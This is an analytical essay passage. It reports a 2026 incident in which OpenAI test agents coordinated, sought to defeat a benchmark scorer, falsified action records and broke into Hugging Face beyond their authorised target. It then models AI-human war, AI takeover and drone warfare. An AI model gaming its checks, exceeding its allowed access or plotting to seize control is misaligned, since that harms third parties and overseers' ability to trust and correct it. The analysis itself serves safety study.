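In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no researcher had set a trap for them. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of test software, then hand in a "flag", a piece of data from inside the software, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, but it had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

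*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. These included the agents' chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it acts. Those notes are the basis for saying that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something.

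Earlier signs had appeared in May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training started leaving notes for each other in a store of software packages they all used. In one of the first notes, an agent asked for a missing file. In late June, agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July.

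OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had impossible tasks because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. On 8 July one of these agents used the new store to post a request for help, and others soon found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

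Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it. They looked for ways to replace the test software with an easier version, falsify the records of their own actions or interfere with the scoring. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the others, some of which delegated the work further.

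Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier tests there. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents exploited flaws in the company's systems and gained control of servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in. OpenAI reported that they ran their own commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped suddenly early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

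### Why the scorer mattered more than the answers

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents already had the flags, and many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of limited use. They lacked a way to make an improper flag look legitimate. The attack also grew out of projects the agents had set up to fool the scorer.

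The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
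| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. These motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the classifications, was also under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, their explanation, unlike OpenAI's, accounts for why agents that already had the flags kept going.

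Two-thirds of these agents also aimed to get infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later. This is the part of the incident that comes closest to matching the instrumental-goal argument. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and access to more systems seemed likely to help, although nobody had given them the goal of obtaining other people's passwords.

They also knew they were going too far. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's statement better than the claim that the AI didn't know. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and many others recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access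 to data because the email would be manipulative. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none that tried.

### From cheating to ruling

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued the score used to measure it. Wiener described the same mismatch in his bottle factory example.

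Training had encouraged this. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that both became more common over the training runs it examined. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. In preliminary tests after the incident, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround its public products. Such a large drop suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the situation rather than on a fixed desire for access, though OpenAI was not an independent judge of its own remedy.

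The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, to gather information for the rest. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead. Many of these volunteers thought they had little chance of passing anyway, and other agents pressed some of them hard. Even so, they were willing to give up their own survival for progress on the shared project, as expected if survival was only an instrumental goal.

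The agents reasoned constantly about how to fool the automated scorer and get past security checks, but very rarely about how to hide from people. A machine planning to take control would have to worry about people most of all. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% managed to make the record of an action differ from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests.

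In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". That seems right as a judgement about agents that work together and ignore limits they understand. But an aim to rule would have to persist from one task to the next and include control over people, and nothing in the transcripts shows either, so it would be a mistake to treat the attack as a small rebellion. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait. The investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

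But the project outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another, which had the same task and more computing time and organised much of the later work. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of OpenAI's software store. Each agent could pick up the work where another had left it, so no single agent needed a lasting aim.

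## Would a conflict of interests lead to war?

Machines and people could have incompatible goals without fighting. Most disputes between states, firms and neighbours end without violence, because fighting destroys part of what both sides want. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asked whether the same would hold between people and AI. He used the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight even though both would do better to settle.

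Goldstein assumes that people and the machines have conflicting aims, that both act rationally, and that they are roughly equal in power.

### What each side would settle for

Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives. Let *p* be A's chance of winning and *d* the share that war destroys. On average, A gets *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

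A will therefore accept any share *x* of at least *p*(1 − *d*). B receives the rest, 1 − *x*, and accepts if that is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range, meaning the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war, is then:

*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The width of this range is *d*, whatever the value of *p*, because *d* is the share of the resources that war would destroy and that the two sides can divide if they avoid it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, A's share can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein's text gives (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) as the upper end of the range, but that is the smallest share B would accept for itself, so the most A could get is 1 minus that amount.

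Unequal strength doesn't cause war in this model. If A has a 90% chance of winning, the range shifts up to 0.72–0.92, and B is better off conceding that much than fighting.

### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at *p*A, while B puts A's chance at *p*B. A demands at least *p*A(1 − *d*), and B offers at most 1 − (1 − *p*B)(1 − *d*). No settlement satisfies both if

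*p*A − *p*B > *d*/(1 − *d*)

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the two sides' estimates of the machines' chance of winning is enough to prevent a peaceful deal. For example, if the machines put their chance at 65% and people put it at 35%, the machines demand at least 52% of the resources and people offer at most 48%.

When war would destroy less, a smaller disagreement about who would win is enough to cause it. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources, the two sides' estimates of one side's chance of winning need to differ by only about 0.11, but if it would destroy half, no disagreement is large enough. A war that both sides expect to win by hacking, with the factories and power stations left intact, is therefore easier to start by miscalculation than a nuclear war.

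Goldstein thinks large gaps are especially likely between people and AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of victory. No such war has happened, weapons that kill people may do nothing to software, and even developers can't reliably read a model's plans from its inner workings. Two equally ignorant sides could still agree on the odds, but Goldstein also gives reasons they might not. Machines and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, each has a reason to bluff, and many people can't imagine losing to AI. With *d* at 0.2, people who are certain of winning would concede at most 0.2, and the machines would prefer to fight if they put their own chance of winning above 25%.

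AI agents can certainly misjudge people, as those in the Hugging Face attack did when they tried to defeat a check that didn't exist.

### A war that nobody misjudges

Even if humans and machines agree on the odds of winning a war, they may fight because those odds are about to change. Suppose they divide resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The machines' chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 next year. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and whoever wins a war this year keeps both years' remaining resources.

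People can expect 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 from fighting now. If they keep the peace, the machines can offer them at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year the machines will be strong enough to give people no more than they could expect from a war then, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to people, so they attack.

The machines would do much better without this war. They would get 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, but 0.92 next year from peace, even if they conceded everything this year. They could prevent the war by guaranteeing people 0.12 next year instead of 0.08, but nothing would make them keep that promise once they were strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

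The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the machines' chance rose only to 0.85, people would lose nothing by waiting. The example also assumes that the stronger side gets its best available settlement next year. If people got their best settlement instead, they would receive 0.28, and peace would be worth up to 1.28.

Preventive attacks do happen. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view of some scholars that Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia's rise. He expects AI to shift power more sharply than in these cases, because its abilities may grow quickly and sometimes in jumps. Fearon argued that rational rivals can often adjust their bargain when power shifts gradually, so jumps are more dangerous than steady growth.

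However, in this example people start the war. Machines would attack first, as they do in the robocalypse, only if they expected an attack and could gain something from surprise. While AI is weak, people can also switch it off, which is easier than fighting a war. The argument therefore applies mainly to machines that people can no longer shut down easily but could probably still defeat.

Some agreements would themselves shift power. The machines would be weaker in every later dispute if they agreed to keep an off switch, and stronger if people let them improve themselves. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next fight.

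### Keeping a war limited

Once a war starts, each side has to decide how far to go. Goldstein describes this choice with a simple game. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| A fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best by doing what the other does. Holding back is worth 0.4 if the other side also holds back and nothing otherwise. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

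The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often limit a war without negotiating, by relying on focal points, which are options that stand out to both sides. People who will win a prize if they all name the same positive number, for example, tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a refusal to use poison gas can be a focal point. Such limits last longer when both sides have something similar to lose, so that each can answer a violation in kind.

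Goldstein thinks machines and people would lack many of these focal points. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could agree to spare, and some of their data centres are in human cities. Biological weapons threaten only people.

This is a good reason to expect such a war to escalate, but not to expect it to begin. It may also underestimate what the two sides would share. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they would probably recognise the usual limits on war. But they might not respect them, because a machine that doesn't breathe loses nothing if both sides use gas. New limits might be easier to keep if they protected something both sides need, such as the electricity grid.

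### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games that include AI, and more research into how models work internally. He also recommends designing AI systems to weigh evidence much as people do. To prevent power shifts, he would limit how fast capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. In the two-year example, keeping the machines' chance of winning at or below 0.85 would be enough, if people could enforce the limit.

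Goldstein's proposals for focal points are stranger. One comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that rivals publish "price lists" for military actions. Applied to AI, such a list might match each human city with a computing cluster that the machines would lose if they attacked it. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. The territory proposal conflicts with his account of power shifts, because a territory with its own data centres and power stations would make the machines stronger in the next dispute, and people could not easily take it back.

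He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing states or in a state of their own, because democracies rarely fight each other. The evidence for this comes entirely from democracies with human voters, who, unlike AI systems, can't gain votes by copying themselves.

### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Goldstein's most developed remedy is trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), he and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. The proposal is meant to protect people, and it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

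Under current law, AI systems are property, and their owners may delete or retrain them. A misaligned system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, with the machines' payoff first in each cell. "Attack" includes violence as well as shutting down or retraining AI.

| | People attack | People leave the machines alone |
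|---|---|---|
| Machines attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Machines leave people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000.

Threats of punishment don't help, because the machines already expect people to delete them. A right not to be deleted is fragile, because people lose whatever the machines gain from it. In the model, such a right can prevent war if a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, but no version of it works if the attack is worth 3,999. A treaty not to fight would also fail, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

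Courts can, however, enforce small contracts. A machine might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than either could get by attacking.

This sum values a deal in the distant future as highly as one made today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later deals would generally just increase the number of deals required. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. They expect billions of deals, though, so the discount from one to the next could be far smaller. But a chance that trade will end has the same effect as a discount. Machines that expect people to cancel their rights, or expect to stop needing people soon, have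 less reason to wait for future deals, so the commitment problem returns.

The model also does not include any gains or losses after one side attacks. Machines that won a war could keep using what they had captured, so peace is better for them only if trading with people is worth more than having those resources to themselves.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, neither side should trade if it expects the other to attack. If the whole series of deals is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If the series is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that trust matters, and argue that granting the rights by law would show the machines that people intend to cooperate.

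### What people could still sell

Trade can last only if people still have something to offer once machines are better than them at every task. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone less able than yourself. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, a machine short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

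They acknowledge an important exception. If the machines are short of energy, people compete with them for it simply by staying alive, and the machines would gain by taking it. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people's work pays enough to live on.

A more serious problem is that machines that need human labour have a reason to keep people alive, but not to leave them in charge. They could disarm people, take over their governments and still have them maintain the servers, which would fit Butler's comparison of people with horses and dogs. Free people may well work better than captives, but the model doesn't show that the difference would be large enough to protect them.

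There is some evidence from human societies that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from people of similar ability, none of whom could manage without everyone else.

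The rights might also help machines become powerful enough to stop trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that even a machine able to win a war has no reason to start one while trade is worth more. They would also deny AI systems comprehensive privacy rights and the right to copy or improve themselves. The proposal depends on these limits, which a misaligned machine would have the most reason to escape.

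Even without any new rights, both sides might do better by keeping the peace while each depends on the other. If a successful attack left the machines without the people who run power stations and make chips, the attack might be worth 2,000 to them instead of 5,000. If people depended just as heavily on the machines, both sides would prefer peace as long as each expected the other to keep it. But if only people were dependent, the machines would still gain from attacking, and people who knew this would attack too. The protection from mutual dependence would also weaken as robots learned to maintain the power stations themselves.

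### Would the machines act as one side?

All these games have two players, but there may be many AI systems with different owners and aims. Goldstein thinks they could organise without a government at first, perhaps by voting online, pooling money in cryptocurrencies and punishing defectors with cyberattacks. Joint action could begin with strikes against employers and grow into protection schemes and taxes. He also points out that most wars today are civil wars, which loosely organised groups can fight.

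Salib and Goldstein suggest that there may be only one AI player. Copies of the first AGI could have identical goals and coordinate their actions, and its success might discourage investment in rivals. The claim about investment looks doubtful while several companies are racing to build AGI, since an early success could just as easily attract more money. The claim about copies is stronger, but identical programs can still aim for different outcomes. If each copy's goal is to pass its own test, they share a goal only in the way that two job applicants do, each seeking success for itself.

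The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far that AI agents can act together without a human telling them to. But nearly all of the agents were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained for teamwork, and they faced similar tests at the same time, so the attack doesn't show that models from rival companies, doing different jobs, would unite against people.

Goldstein proposes building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to combine. But a divided set of machines has no representative who can promise peace on behalf of the rest. People have the same problem, since no government can bind all the others, and some might side with the machines. A war between mixed alliances of people and machines therefore seems at least as plausible as one between all people and all machines.

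### When one side is much stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to machines with roughly human-level power. He thinks that weaker machines pose little risk and that much stronger ones have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants. He considers the human-level range wide, but if AI passes through it in a few months, there will be little time to build courts, treaties or trust.

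Salib and Goldstein think bargaining would remain worthwhile even for machines far more capable than humans. A machine could disregard the losses of war only if it could win with little effort and almost no risk, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. These conditions are hard to meet, though less so for a machine that cared little about what the war destroyed.

If machines have a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, they will accept no less than about 98% of the resources, and people will concede up to about 99%. A bargaining range still exists, so the model doesn't predict war. But every peaceful settlement in that range leaves people with between 1% and 2% of the resources. A government that understood those odds would do better to surrender than to fight, and the machines could take over without a battle.

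## Could better-designed machines beat human forces in the field?

Surrendering to machines without a battle makes sense only if they could win one. The closest thing to a test is Russia's war in Ukraine, where armies have used uncrewed weapons on a larger scale than ever before. People still direct most of these weapons, so the war is better evidence of what machines can physically do than of how they would command an army.

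### What a weapon gains without a crew

Supporters of uncrewed weapons usually cite five advantages: the weapons have no crew to carry or protect, react faster, can share what they learn, are expendable, and can be mass-produced cheaply.

An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit or oxygen and can turn harder than a human body can stand. A warship without a crew needs no bunks or drinking water, and poison gas can't harm it. But crews also make repairs, and a ship without one has to return to port when a pipe bursts. Most drones in Ukraine still have human operators, who control them from a distance. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army drawing on 38 interviews, describes the drone operator as the most valuable asset on the battlefield and the enemy's first target. An AI that flew the drone would remove that weakness, though people would still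 have to charge the battery and attach the explosive.

Fast reactions matter most in the last seconds of an attack. The most common weapon at the front is the "first-person-view" (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video goggles. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier whose knee was shattered by an FPV drone recalls having no time to pick up his rifle. A human was probably flying the drone, so its advantage was flight speed rather than quick thinking. An AI might react faster than a human pilot, but faster reactions wouldn't speed up the delivery of ammunition to the front.

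Shared learning works best for software. Once one machine has learned to get past a new jammer, its owner can copy the lesson to every machine of the same type, whereas an army has to train each recruit from scratch. But identical machines also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will fool them all until someone corrects the software. People also copy good ideas quickly. In March 2024, a Ukrainian expert documented Russian drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt. According to Molloy, Ukrainians reproduced the technique a week later.

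Mass production is the best-documented advantage. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. She calls this a 900 per cent rise, but it is 900-fold. Those factories are part of a human economy, and Ukraine still depends almost entirely on China for magnets, motors and processors.

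With so many drones, commanders can accept losses they would never accept among soldiers. According to Ukrainian-side figures in Euromaidan Press (2026), Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and Ukraine launched 50% more. Russia suffered about 39,300 casualties that month, up to 90% of them from FPV drones. Ukraine therefore used roughly 13 drones for each casualty they caused, although many were presumably aimed at vehicles and buildings. Soldiers facing that loss rate would soon refuse to go. An army can keep launching drones despite such losses, but it runs out within weeks if deliveries stop.

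### Lanchester's square law

How much better would each machine have to be to beat a larger human force? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester offered an answer in 1914. Let *M* be the number of machines and *H* the number of human fighters. Each machine puts *m* opponents out of action per hour, and each human puts out *h*. Losses then follow two equations:

d*H*/d*t* = −*mM*

d*M*/d*t* = −*hH*

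Together they imply that *mM*² − *hH*² stays the same throughout the battle. The machines win if this quantity is positive and lose if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its size. Size is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose 300 machines, each nine times as effective as a human opponent, face 1,000 people. The machines' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the people's is 1,000² = 1,000,000. The people win, with about 436 left. With 350 machines, the machines' strength rises to 1,102,500, and they win with about 107 left. A force with half as many fighters as its opponent needs four times the effectiveness to match it.

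A machine can be "nine times as effective" by shooting nine times as fast, by being nine times as hard to destroy, or by being three times better at both. Software copies without weapons don't count towards *M*. The hundreds of millions of AI workers that Karnofsky imagines could plan and aim for the existing machines, but that would raise only *m*, which the law doesn't square.

The law assumes that every fighter can see and shoot at every enemy, switches to a new target as soon as the old one falls, and stays equally effective to the end. It also assumes that nobody arrives late or runs away. Real battles break most of these assumptions. In a tunnel where fighters meet one at a time, a side's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than their square, and the 300 machines would beat the 1,000 people with about 189 left. The machines would also win if they could fight the people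 in two separate groups of 500, with about 249 machines left after the first fight and 186 after the second. Better coordination could therefore help machines more than better guns.

J. H. Engel found in 1954 that Lanchester's equations, with reinforcements added, closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, a small island where the defenders fought almost to the last man. Later attempts to fit them to the much larger battle of Kursk worked poorly. The equations are also poorly suited to the war in Ukraine, because an FPV drone that explodes on its target is ammunition, not a fighter. That war depends much more on how quickly each side replaces what it uses.

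### What drones have changed in Ukraine

In the Ukraine war, drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French research institute cited by Reuters. A Latvian intelligence service estimated the share at 70 to 80% on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Some later figures are higher, such as the one in the title of Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones* (2026), which also reports a British gift of more than 120,000 drones. Ukraine has an interest in showing donors that drones work, but drones are also the main cause of casualties in the French and Latvian estimates.

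Drones have changed how armies move in Ukraine. Reuters describes a "kill zone" along the 1,200-kilometre front where nearly any movement is dangerous. Tank crews hide their vehicles under netting and use the tanks as artillery. Wounded soldiers take more than three days on average to reach one hospital.

The killing has not led to a conquest. The Latvian service concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side, and Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that Russian advances have largely stalled this year. Both armies have drones, so we can't tell from this war what would happen if only one side did. But the war does suggest that an uprising would soon face drones as well as use them.

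Aircraft also can't occupy a town. Molloy reports this as an army cliché, but it seriously limits any force that wants to rule. Ground robots might be able to occupy towns one day. Ukraine's defence minister said they carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, and Reuters describes their growing use to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

Machines have taken over some of the aiming. Software on some drones can guide them through the last part of the flight when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. But a Ukrainian soldier whose brigade uses 14 kinds of interceptor drone told Molloy that every manufacturer was trying to build a fully autonomous one and none had succeeded yet. A successful interception still takes two trained crews, one of them reading the radar.

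### Ways to stop a drone

Jamming, the first widespread defence, drowns out the radio signals between drone and pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. Pilots responded by changing frequencies, adding guidance software and using fibre-optic cable. A cable-guided drone can also search basements and tunnels, where a radio signal would fail. But the spool is heavy, the cable snags on trees, and soldiers have shot down slow-moving cable-guided drones with shotguns.

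A machine force that needed no pilots would be immune to jammed control signals, but it would still have to see its targets. In November 2025, Russian vehicles advanced on Pokrovsk under dense fog that hid them from Ukrainian drones. Cold also drains batteries, and ice on the propellers can bring down a small aircraft.

Ukraine now also uses drones to destroy drones. One Ukrainian brigade says interceptor drones account for a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over the country. Attacking drones suffer heavy losses on both sides. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed more than 260,000 engagements against Russian drones between January and 11 August, though UK Defence Journal (2026), which reports the figure, warns about comparing different counts. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a British estimate that only about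 a tenth of the long-range drones Ukraine sends into Russia reach their targets, even when they have saturated or broken through Russian air defences.

Lasers and high-power microwaves could make defence much cheaper, since they use electricity instead of missiles. Britain's defence ministry says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10. But a laser has to stay on one target long enough to burn through it, and fog or smoke weakens the beam. A microwave weapon can disable the circuits of many drones at once at short range. The American company Epirus said its Leonidas system stopped 49 drones with a single pulse in a 2025 demonstration. Neither autonomy nor a fibre-optic cable protects a drone from microwaves, so people would have a weapon that harms robots far more than it harms people. Shielding can protect a drone, but it adds weight.

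### The price of stopping one

Armies compare such defences by cost exchange, the cost of stopping a weapon relative to the cost of the weapon itself. The usual example is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, America's Gulf allies fired hundreds of Patriot missiles at Shaheds. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* puts the price of one Patriot at 80 to 200 times that of one drone. American forces fired few or no Patriots at drones, instead using air-to-air missiles that cost up to $1 million each.

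The drone's price is less certain than these comparisons suggest. Phenomenal World (2026) traces how analysts estimated it and finds figures from $20,000 to about $80,000. Even at $80,000, a Patriot costs 50 times as much as the drone.

Ukraine has found much cheaper ways to do the same job. Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026) gives the prices of its interceptors.

| Weapon | Approximate price | Source |
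|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drone | Several hundred dollars | Reuters |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | Delo.ua |
| Griffen jet interceptor | Under $10,000 | Delo.ua |
| Shahed attack drone | $20,000–50,000 | El Cronista |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | El Cronista |
| THAAD high-altitude interceptor | $12 million | El Cronista |

A $2,500 interceptor that destroys a $35,000 drone turns the exchange firmly in the defender's favour. But the sticker price leaves out misses, radars and wages:

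cost per target destroyed = (interceptors used × price + cost of detection and crews) ÷ targets destroyed

Delo.ua's *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие* describes a hypothetical case in which a unit destroys 100 jet-powered Shaheds. It uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each and spends $400,000 on everything else, so destroying each Shahed costs $24,000. The attacker can raise that cost by using a better drone. In October 2026, Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of the jet-powered ones, which leave defenders less time.

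Firing a $4 million missile at a much cheaper drone can be worthwhile if it saves a power station, provided there is another missile for the next drone. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, told Fox News that "capacity is even more important than cheap". The war in the Gulf supports his point. The United Arab Emirates claimed to have intercepted over 90% of incoming weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026), while stocks ran down across the region. The United States used about half its THAAD interceptors in the war. CSIS expects restocking American munitions to take one to four years, Fortune (2026) reports.

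Cost exchange favours the side with the cheaper weapon, whether or not that side is human. An AI with access to factories could send more cheap drones than people had interceptors, but people could also use cheap drones against the humanoid robot soldiers seen in films. If one of these robots cost $30,000, the same money would buy 60 FPV drones at $500 each. Even if it took 13 drones to stop one robot, people would spend $6,500 to destroy a machine worth more than four times as much.

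### Small armies that conquered, and strong ones that lost

Many small, well-equipped armies have beaten much larger ones. At Omdurman in 1898, about 26,000 British and Egyptian troops with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats faced some 50,000 Sudanese. The British and Egyptian troops killed more than 10,000 Sudanese, and fewer than 50 of their own died. By Lanchester's law, they needed to be only about four times as effective per soldier to win, and they were far more effective than that. Their supplies came by a railway they had built across the desert for the campaign.

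Superior weapons did not save the British at Isandlwana in 1879, when about 20,000 Zulus, most carrying spears, overran a force of roughly 1,800 and killed over 1,300. The square law suggests that each defender would have had to be more than 120 times as effective as each attacker for an even fight, though the law fits hand-to-hand combat poorly. In the Second World War, Germany built about 1,350 Tiger I tanks, which could destroy an American Sherman at ranges where the Sherman could do little in return, but the United States built nearly 50,000 Shermans.

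An advantage in weapons may also not last. Ethiopia had bought many modern rifles, some from Italy, before it destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. People fighting machines would have an even better chance to copy their enemy's designs, because they would probably have created the first versions themselves.

The Spanish conquests are the most alarming precedent because the conquerors were so few. They had the advantage of surprise, as well as help from disease and local allies. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting and seized him from among thousands of mostly unarmed attendants, which paralysed an empire whose armies were still intact. That ambush would be a more useful example for a clever machine than Omdurman, which was won by superior firepower. But even successful conquerors may fail to keep control. The American-led coalition won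 nearly every battle in Afghanistan for 20 years, but the Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

Europe's colonial armies also had arms factories that their opponents could not attack. Nobody in Sudan could bomb the British factories that made the guns. Rebel machines would at first depend on factories and power stations inside countries that people governed, within easy reach of human weapons.

### What a machine army would live on

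In *Robot Apocalypse*, the cartoonist Randall Munroe imagined every machine suddenly turning on people with only the technology it already had. Munroe once worked on robots at NASA, where his main lesson was that they never work properly. Laboratory robots charge at the door and fall over, and factory robots can't leave their mountings. About ten million cars are on American roads at any moment and could kill many of their occupants, but parked cars can't find anyone to run over. Military drones do real harm until they run out of fuel and missiles. Nuclear weapons are his one serious worry, though detonating them might damage the machines' own electronics.

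Some of this is out of date. Robotaxis can now find their way through a city, and armies have millions of small armed drones that didn't exist when he wrote. But fuel is still a problem. A small drone typically flies for minutes before it needs a new battery, and drones that explode have to be replaced.

People run the chargers, power stations and factories that each battery depends on. Chips are the hardest part to replace. The most advanced ones come from a few plants, mostly in Taiwan, and those plants depend on printing machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. Machines could fight for a while on captured stocks, but to outlast humanity they would need the whole supply chain, including the mines and the repair shops. Singer called such self-sufficiency far beyond anything that existed in 2009.

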